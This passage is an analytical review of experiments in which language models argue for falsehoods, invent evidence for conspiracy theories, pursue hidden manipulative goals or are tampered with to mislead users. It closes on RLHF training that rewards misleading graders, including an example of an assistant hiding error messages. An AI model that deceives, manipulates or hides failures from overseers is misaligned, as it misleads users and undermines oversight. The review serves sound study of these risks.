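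People may change their answers for reasons other than the AI system's argument. Being asked twice may make them think harder, or they may guess what the researchers hope to see. As in studies of advice, researchers therefore need a comparison group that answers alone. They can add a group that hears a human argue for the falsehood, to test whether the AI system misleads people more than a human does, and a group that hears the same model argue for the truth, to test whether the model is less persuasive when its claim is false.

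### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. The other 354 people were persuaders, who were randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to argue for on each question and earned money when a quiz taker chose it.

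Another 354 quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, in place of a human persuader, and 180 worked alone. Quiz takers with a partner knew that it might be a person or an AI system and that its advice might not help. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
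| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as paid humans' false arguments did. About 45 percent of answers were wrong when Claude argued for a wrong one, but about 30 percent would have been wrong without its arguments, so only the difference is evidence of deception.

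Relative to the number of answers each could change, Claude's truthful arguments were clearly more effective than its false ones. People answering alone got about 70 percent of questions right, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, which cut errors by 41 percent (12.2/29.8). False arguments lowered it by 15.1 points, which cut right answers by 22 percent (15.1/70.2). The larger drop in points therefore doesn't show that people were easier to mislead than to inform. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest that future quizzes use questions that people get right about half the time.

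A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy fell from 75.3 percent among people working alone to 57.8 percent when the model argued for the wrong answer. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so it compared the model with those in the original experiment.

### Conspiracy theories and accurate claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that people usually care about more than trivia answers. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 could continue. A model then argued for or against the theory, starting from the reasons the participant had given. An automated fact-check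 classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points:

| Model | Participants | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | part of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
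| Gemini 3 Pro | part of 1,272 | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | part of 1,272 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant estimated a 49 percent chance that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant raised the estimate to 99 percent.

In the two experiments that allowed GPT-4o to lie, it on average raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it. But with the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The false arguments mostly persuaded people that a theory might have some merit, whereas the true ones led more people to abandon a theory altogether.

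Every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so there was no control group that discussed an unrelated subject. The first experiment therefore establishes a gap of about 26 points between the two groups, but not how much of that gap came from raising belief. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. If that was also true here, the split in the table is right.

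GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of conversations with or without them. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. How easily someone can use a model to spread falsehoods therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

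In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims rated false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The instruction did not noticeably weaken its arguments against the theories.

Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller rise largely to conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15 percent of conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64 percent of its earlier size. Had the model complied every time, the expected rise would have been about 0.64 × 11.9 = 7.6 points. Weaker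 arguments thus explain roughly 4 points of the 7-point reduction, and the conversations in which the model did not comply explain the other 3. The two groups compared were recruited separately, and the later group was about eleven years younger on average, although age did not predict who was easy to persuade.

The belief that remained is harder to prevent, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Mary did this when she told her boyfriend about Valentino's mononucleosis. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. A person could check every sentence in such a conversation, find few errors, and still be misled.

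### Why an explanation persuades more than a label

A model can also mislead in a couple of sentences. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each one true or false, wrongly about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

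A false label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. False explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than false labels did.

When an AI system only labels a claim true or false, readers have to judge the label by how much they trust the system. An explanation adds apparent evidence, which may convince readers who would not take the system's word alone. Specific details also make an invented event easier to picture and harder to dismiss. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation of why the headline was true described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

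Readers responded to the quality of the reasoning. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that their facts would not have established the conclusion even if true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with valid ones. Adding an explanation had raised belief by about the same amount, which suggests that the reasons helped persuade readers and that length or a confident tone was not enough.

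Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a false one. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. The study's illustration of its trivia items contains a mistake. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. A faulty trivia item would not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

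A later experiment measured how much people trust a wrong answer that comes with a good explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an answer and an explanation from Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available Meta model. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

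When people said they had relied on the explanation, they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that users cannot detect wrong answers when the explanation is persuasive. But people who spot a wrong answer will often say they relied on their own knowledge, which removes their ratings from this comparison and leaves those of people who had little except the explanation to go on. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher.

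On easy questions, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine, where a reader must accept many facts without checking them, but much less in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps. The study measured trust without first asking people for their own answers, so it is unknown how many changed their minds. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand.

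The most trusted explanations of wrong answers tended to combine a neutral tone with statistics, citations or equations. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Of the style features that Liu and colleagues tested together, only these words statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage. They cannot fully explain it, because DeepSeek used them even more often and persuaded fewer people.

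### Tactics, and who resists them

Researchers can also ask which kinds of deceptive argument work. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, collected 3,360 arguments from Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models that had been free to deceive. Human coders and language models labelled the tactics in them, and no model labelled its own family's arguments. Five experts in AI safety then merged the labels into eight strategies:

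| Strategy | Main appeal | What the argument does |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Logic | Invents facts or selects data misleadingly |
| Logical fallacies | Logic | Draws a conclusion that its premises do not support |
| Topic manipulation | Logic | Changes the subject, for example by attacking opponents |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Logic | Stays vague and demands that others disprove the claim |
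| Emotional manipulation | Emotion | Uses hope, fear or pity in place of reasons |
| Appeal to social norms | Emotion | Claims that most people or countries already agree |
| Manipulative framing | Emotion | Uses loaded words and metaphors |
| Authority misuse | Credibility | Invents experts' support or quotes them out of context |

Yeo and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments and showed them to 602 people. Each person read arguments on ten topics on which few people have firm views, such as lab-grown meat and the regulation of space tourism. For each strategy, a separate group of about 60 people read arguments that used it. Another group read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that used only facts. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

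Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation moved people significantly further than honest argument did, and only when the argument opposed the reader's existing view. Information manipulation moved 69.7 percent of ratings in the intended direction when it opposed the reader's view, compared with 35.2 percent when it supported that view. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since people who already agree strongly cannot agree much more. The other six strategies showed no sign of persuading people more than honest argument did, though they may have small effects that groups of 60 are too small to detect.

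Some of the ten people interviewed changed their minds even though they did not believe the details. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" to be true, but found the argument plausible without it. Another doubted the invented research figures, yet moved from strongly opposing a ban on petrol cars to being neutral. The false numbers seem to have drawn these readers' attention to an argument they could believe without them.

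Results differ on whether knowledge protects people. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic shifted their views less when a deceptive argument opposed them. Among Danry and colleagues' participants, those who said they knew more about a false headline's subject believed it slightly more after a false explanation. Results also differ for the cognitive reflection test, which uses short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. High scorers resisted opposing arguments better in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, but Danry and colleagues found that high scores gave no reliable protection.

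Both studies asked people to rate their own knowledge. Someone who follows the news may feel well informed about a headline without knowing whether the event happened. Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because people were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could apply their own knowledge to the question. Knowing the answer seems to help more than a general sense of knowing the subject. To test this properly, researchers would need to measure knowledge with questions that have right answers.

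### Persuasion without deception

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and checked the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A model pushed to produce as many facts as possible could become more persuasive because it offers more evidence, and less accurate because it runs out of good evidence, so the false claims may not be what persuades people. The conspiracy experiments suggest that more false claims do not reliably mean more persuasion. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories, 88.6 percent of its claims were false and it raised belief by 16.1 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, 40.7 percent were false and belief rose by 23.2 points. Three models are too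 few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also refused or failed to argue for the theory more often than Claude did.

A persuasion score cannot show deception by itself, because people can change their minds for good reasons. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the persuasion studies good news because evidence and argument changed people's minds. The conspiracy experiments partly support him, since the same methods led many participants to doubt false theories. Those conversations don't count as deception, however large the effect.

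Stafford's argument is weaker when the evidence may be invented. Participants who talked to GPT-4o with its safeguards removed rated its arguments for conspiracy theories stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Their trust in AI systems also rose more after they were misled. Responding to evidence is rational, but it protects people only if they can tell real evidence from invented evidence, and few people can check a dozen claims in a five-minute chat.

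The best evidence of deception comes from questions with known answers. Whether shops should sell lab-grown meat has no correct answer, so a reader who changes her mind after reading an AI's argument about it has not necessarily formed a false belief. To find out whether the argument deceived her, researchers would have to ask whether she believed the statistics the AI invented.

### Whether people are gullible

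In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are vigilant about what others tell them. If humans had readily accepted harmful messages, others would have exploited them, so he expects people to have ways of protecting themselves. According to the evidence he reviews, people check a message against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate arguments critically. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that politicians, preachers and advertisers almost never change public opinion much. He thinks people are more often too hard to influence than too easy.

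The experiments are more compatible with this than their headline results suggest. Checking a claim against existing beliefs helps people least when they have no firm belief, and the researchers deliberately chose such cases. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who was confident that a theory was true or false, and Yeo and colleagues picked the topics with the most neutral opinions, so neither study shows that a model could convert a firm sceptic. Even in the quiz, most answers were still right when Claude argued for a wrong one.

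Quiz takers also adjusted their trust in Claude during the quiz. At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question, mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80 percent confident in a right answer despite Claude's false argument, people followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. If this drop occurred only because those people knew more and would have resisted anyway, it should also have appeared with human persuaders, and it did not.

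People can become vigilant in this way only if they catch the system in a falsehood, which requires knowing at least one of the answers. It also takes time. At a loss of 1 point per question, Claude would still have been about 4 points ahead of the humans at the tenth question. People who had a single conversation about one conspiracy theory had no series of answers to learn from.

False beliefs reported minutes after a conversation may not last, and none of these experiments measured them days or weeks later. Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. But what a person reads afterwards is likely to support a true belief and may contradict a false one, so the durability of corrections is weak evidence of how long deception lasts.

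The conspiracy experiments did test whether people could be talked out of their new beliefs. When a model had argued someone into a theory, the researchers told them after the final ratings that the model might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99 percent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 percent.

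The beliefs were easy to reverse, at least within the hour. But the correction came immediately, addressed each claim and followed an admission that the model had probably misled the person. People deceived outside an experiment seldom get any of these. The fall below the starting point is unsurprising, because in the second conversation an AI system argued against the theory, and such arguments had lowered belief by 12 points on their own.

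Another objection is that paid volunteers in an online study have little reason to resist being misled. The quiz participants had some reason, because they lost money when they accepted a wrong answer, and Claude still misled them. But the sums were small, and nobody had to defend a mistake in front of friends or colleagues.

Costello and colleagues came closer to that situation in their last experiment, where participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for a theory, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 points with Grok 4, but neither rise was statistically significant. People were more careful about what they would say in public than about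 what they had come to believe, which gives some support to Mercier's view. But people can act on a false belief about their health or savings without telling anyone.

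## Experiments that compare one domain with another

The quiz and conspiracy experiments cannot show whether people are easier to mislead about trivia or politics, because the experiments also differ in their models, participants and measures. To compare domains, researchers have to use the same method in each. Most studies that do this use different people for each domain, and only a few give the same people several tasks.

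### Gemini 3 Pro on policy, investments and health

In the largest comparison, Akbulut and colleagues evaluated Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three fields and three countries. Across the three countries, 3,603 people considered a public policy, 3,309 considered an investment and 3,189 considered a health supplement. Nobody took part in more than one field.

In the policy experiments, participants said how far they supported a proposal, such as ending a tax break for private schools in Britain. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Every experiment then followed the same steps:

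1. Participants gave their starting position on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They either chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges or turned over six information cards.
3. They gave their position again.
4. They decided whether to act on it, both through a commitment such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by giving up or risking bonus money.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first two talked to Gemini, which they gave a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For the first group, they told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics (*explicit steering*). For the second, they did not ask it to manipulate, and told it not to invent facts or deceive. The third group read the cards, which also favoured one side, so the experiment measures how much more a conversation moved people than one-sided reading did.

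A preference counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the distance to the end of the scale it already leaned towards, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. It counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured.

Akbulut and colleagues compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their preference after explicit steering and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328 = 0.96. For card readers, the odds were 99/489 = 0.20. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 4.8. The shares of people who strengthened their preference were 49 and 17 percent, so the share in finance was about 2.9 times as large, not 4.8 times.

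The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts, with odds ratios relative to the cards in brackets:

| Outcome | Field | Cards | Hidden goal only | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| | Policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| | Health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Preference reversed | Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
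| | Policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| | Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| | Policy | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| | Health | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health on all three outcomes. In health, Gemini given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Finance was also the only field where people committed money significantly more often after talking to Gemini. In policy, about 40 percent of people signed a petition after talking to Gemini, compared with 34 percent after reading the cards, but the smaller rise in donations could be due to chance.

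The betting result in finance is hard to interpret as harm. Participants could keep a bonus of one pound or dollar (60 rupees in India) or stake it on the split they had chosen. In the British and American versions, the stake would double, stay the same or halve. If doubling and halving were equally likely, a £1 stake would return more than £1 on average, so taking the bet was not obviously a mistake. The measure also counts people who bet on a split that Gemini had argued against. Talking to Gemini made people more willing to bet on their split, perhaps because they became more confident in it, whether or not Gemini had favoured it.

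### How the control cards affect the ranking

The cards were unusually persuasive in health, where they were reviews from a focus group. One began "Option A is no joke". The finance cards summarised analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. The odds ratios use the cards as the baseline, so persuasive cards make the model look weaker.

Ranking the fields by Gemini's own percentages gives a different order. With explicit steering, 59 percent of people strengthened their preference in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance, the reverse of the ranking by odds ratio. For reversed preferences, finance still ranks first, but health moves ahead of policy. The percentages are not a fair ranking either, because people may change their minds more readily about an unfamiliar supplement than about a political issue, whatever they read. A group in each field that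 saw no one-sided material would have helped to separate Gemini's influence from people's readiness to change their minds. It is safer to conclude that a conversation added a lot to the effect of one-sided reading in finance and little in health.

Gemini also behaved differently in health. Participants in the explicit steering condition rated its knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 in health, 4.2 in finance and 4.4 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to its instructions and made the conversation less engaging. The weak effect in health is therefore poor evidence that people resist bad medical advice, since a more engaging chatbot might have influenced them more.

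A high rate of persuasion in finance does not establish a high rate of deception because, as with the arguments about lab-grown meat, people can change their preference without forming a false belief. There was no right choice between the two funds, and in some conversations Gemini argued for the steady one.

The closing survey came closer to measuring deception. Participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself", which was false because Gemini was pursuing a hidden goal. With explicit steering, agreement averaged 3.8 out of 5 in finance, 3.5 in policy and 3.0 in health. On average, people in finance leaned towards a false belief that made Gemini's goal easier to reach, while people in health did not. But nobody talked to an impartial Gemini for comparison, so some participants may have already formed this belief from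 using other chatbots.

### Manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. The model found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when Gemini was explicitly steered and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet policy views changed about equally often in the two groups. The counts are rough because the model labelled 95 percent of clear examples correctly, but its labels matched human raters' labels on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones. Such errors are still unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

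Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt after a participant refused to change their mind.

The tactics may matter more in other fields. In health, explicit steering reversed 55 percent of opposing preferences, significantly more than the 41 percent reversed with a hidden goal alone. The researchers did not count tactics in the health conversations, so whether the tactics caused the difference is unknown.

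### Differences between countries

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments and give up money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their preferences. Americans strengthened their policy views and donated more often than Britons.

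These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not that Gemini affected them more or less. For example, if people in one country donate more readily regardless of what they read, their donation figures will be higher in all three groups.

The material also changed with the country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the status of gig workers, while Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of facial recognition. The Indian funds offered bigger gains and losses. Some of the difference between countries may therefore come from the material. The difference is a good reason not to assume that American or British findings hold in India,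 but it does not show which population is easier to deceive.

### Financial and emotional decisions

A smaller trial comes closer to measuring mistakes because the researchers decided in advance which choice was best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people three imaginary situations, either all about purchases or all about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were products that did not exist, were excessive or made the buyer dependent on them. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

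Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant. Others had one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third group had one that also received a set of established psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option:

| Assistant | Financial | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
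| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Adding the tactics did not increase the effect of the hidden aim, which fits the policy results for Gemini. An assistant with a hidden aim can apparently push someone towards an option without being given manipulation tactics.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, because 49.4 percent of them shifted to a harmful option, compared with 32.2 percent of emotional decisions. But these figures include the people who had a neutral assistant, who also made more harmful choices in finance. The difference may exist only because the purchases were harder to judge.

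Subtracting the neutral group's rate gives a better estimate of the hidden aim's effect. By this measure, the hidden aim raised harmful shifts by 33.1 percentage points in finance and 29.5 points in emotional decisions. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent for the one with the hidden aim. Those figures put the financial effect at 26.5 points, which is smaller than the emotional one. With only about 39 people in each group, the trial is good evidence of a large effect in both fields, but not of which effect is larger.

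Participants were more suspicious of the assistants when discussing finance than when discussing emotional problems. In finance, 13.2 percent of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim, and 28.9 percent did so when it also had tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 percent, not significantly above the 2.5 percent for the neutral assistant. The extra suspicion in finance did not lead to fewer harmful choices. In both fields, at least three quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

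Some of these people probably formed false beliefs, such as that a nonexistent product was real. Others may have chosen to vent their feelings without believing anything false. The assistant with tactics also invented information in only 3.9 percent of its financial responses and 1.9 percent of its emotional ones. The situations were imaginary, which may have made people less careful. But the researchers excluded people with health conditions that could make them vulnerable to distress, and those people may be easier to manipulate.

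### Compromised assistants at work

An assistant can also deceive its user on behalf of an outsider who has tampered with it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, who each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking travel. Participants did not know that the assistant was compromised. In the researchers' checks with GPT-4o, the tampering worked in 98.9 percent of runs, so participants almost always had something to notice.

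The researchers later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. People who had seen only a general notice at the start answered "yes" or "unsure" for 8.6 percent of tasks and correctly described the problem in 2.7 percent. A constant reminder raised the share of tasks in which people noticed something to 20 percent, and an interrupting alert raised it to 25 percent. However, the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups.

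Participants rarely noticed problems, even across very different kinds of work. With only the general notice, they noticed a problem in 6.3 percent of cover-letter tasks, 7.9 percent of travel tasks and 9.8 percent of web searches. The rate for the medical task was similar, at 7.3 percent, although participants rated its consequences as the most serious.

These figures do not measure how many people acted on a false belief. Someone who never suspected the assistant could still have chosen the best candidate after reading the applications. Someone who reported a problem may have been guessing. No group used an untampered assistant, so we can't tell how often people report something unusual when nothing is wrong. Guessing is less likely to explain the 2.7 percent figure, which counts only people who gave a correct description.

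Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which professionals noticed fewer problems than general users did. With only the general notice, professionals noticed 6.8 percent of problems and general users noticed 9.6 percent. In two coding tasks, professionals noticed 0 and 9.1 percent, compared with 8.1 and 13.5 percent for general users. The researchers attribute this to specialists concentrating on whether the assistant's work is good and assuming it did the work honestly.

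The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a paradox is weak. The overall percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for professionals and 33 of 342 for general users. If the two groups were equally good at noticing, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each person's three answers as independent.

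"Professionals" here also meant people with advanced computing expertise, whatever the task. A programmer missing a problem in a medical report doesn't show that medical knowledge fails to protect doctors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that experts in medicine, recruitment or finance might behave differently. Their results are better evidence that computing expertise gives little protection than that it makes people easier to deceive.

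### Whether the same people are fooled each time

Each participant in Li and colleagues' study completed three tasks, so the totals hint at whether the same people kept noticing problems. Across all the warning conditions, participants noticed something in 14.1 percent of the 909 tasks, or about 128. If noticing a problem in one task were unrelated to noticing one in another, about 110 people would have noticed at least one. The number would have been only about 43 if the same people had noticed every time. In fact, 85 people noticed an attack, which suggests that noticing was partly concentrated in the same people. But people who find everything a little unusual would produce the same pattern without being any better at detecting deception.

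In a more direct test, *Untangling the Web of Deceit* (Sarno and Allan, 2026), a representative sample of people sorted genuine emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails from deceptive ones. Some participants finished one kind of item before starting the next. Others switched between kinds at random, as people do when they use a phone, and this generally slowed them down.

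People who struggled with one kind of deception tended to struggle with the others. Those with higher scores on digital literacy and cognitive reflection tended to do better, though Sarno and Allan found only a modest benefit. These results are the best evidence that some individuals are broadly vulnerable. However, all five tasks required similar skills, such as judging whether a sender or source was genuine, and participants knew that some items were deceptive. None of them talked with an AI system that was trying to mislead them.

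Even when people misled in one domain are more likely to be misled in another, most of them may not be. Suppose an AI system misleads 30 percent of people in medicine and 30 percent in finance, and the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.2. The share of people it misleads in both is then 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.132. So 44 percent (0.132/0.3) of the people it misleads in medicine are also misled in finance, compared with 30 percent of people overall, and the other 56 percent are not.

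The connection seems to weaken as the tasks become less alike. *Framing digital inauthenticity* (Sarno, Solorio and colleagues, 2026) compared fraudulent emails and text messages with AI-generated faces. Participants did worse on the faces, and the researchers suggest that people's vulnerability may carry over only between methods that share a type of content, such as text or images.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge whether 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic, were real. The researchers then calculated each person's sensitivity (d′) for both. People did better than chance on each, but those who were better at detecting synthetic faces were not reliably better at detecting synthetic voices. Their confidence predicted their accuracy for faces but not for voices.

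The paper's title is stronger than its result. Forty judgements give an imprecise score for each person, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If the true correlation were 0.3 and both reliabilities were 0.5, the expected correlation would be 0.15, and a study of 172 people would miss it about half the time. Ivory and colleagues say that the design might explain why they found no connection. The result makes a strong general ability unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

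Skill at spotting falsehoods also carries over poorly to conversations with a manipulative AI system. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people took a test of susceptibility to misinformation and talked to AI systems that used manipulative tactics. People who did better on the test flagged the manipulation slightly more often (a correlation of 0.19), but they complied with it about as often as everyone else (−0.07). These analyses were exploratory, and a sample of 150 could miss a small protective effect. Still, the results are consistent with those for financial decisions in Sabour and colleagues' trial, where people voiced more suspicion but didn't make better choices.

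A general tendency to be persuaded may exist, but it is hard to detect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments that included a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. People with higher scores were persuaded somewhat more often in all three, but the link was statistically reliable only in the third experiment and in the combined data. The clearest sign of susceptibility was a low "need for cognition", meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking. That trait could make someone easier to mislead in any field, whereas knowledge would help only in the fields they know. None of these experiments measured both the trait and people's knowledge across several fields.

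## People grading AI work they cannot fully check

In most experiments so far, someone told the AI system to mislead people. Deception could also arise without that instruction, because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people approve of work that looks right to them even when it is wrong.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the correct answer, the answer a person with limited time approves of, and the answer the reward model scores highest can be different. Training acts only on the score. If graders tend to accept confident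 arguments for wrong answers, the reward model learns to score those arguments highly, and the chatbot produces more of them. Those false answers would count as deception, since the chatbot is rewarded for producing them because people believe them.

### Graders who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this training favours when graders cannot see everything the system did. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, or run commands whose results appear only in a log. The grader sees the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates that. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the grader gives to s′ after seeing the log o. The rating is then the expected value under the grader's belief:

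G_obs = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Training raises the average of G_obs, which can differ from the average of G.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can now try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also switch off error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant either stopped there or failed and hid the error. Suppose the grader puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent.

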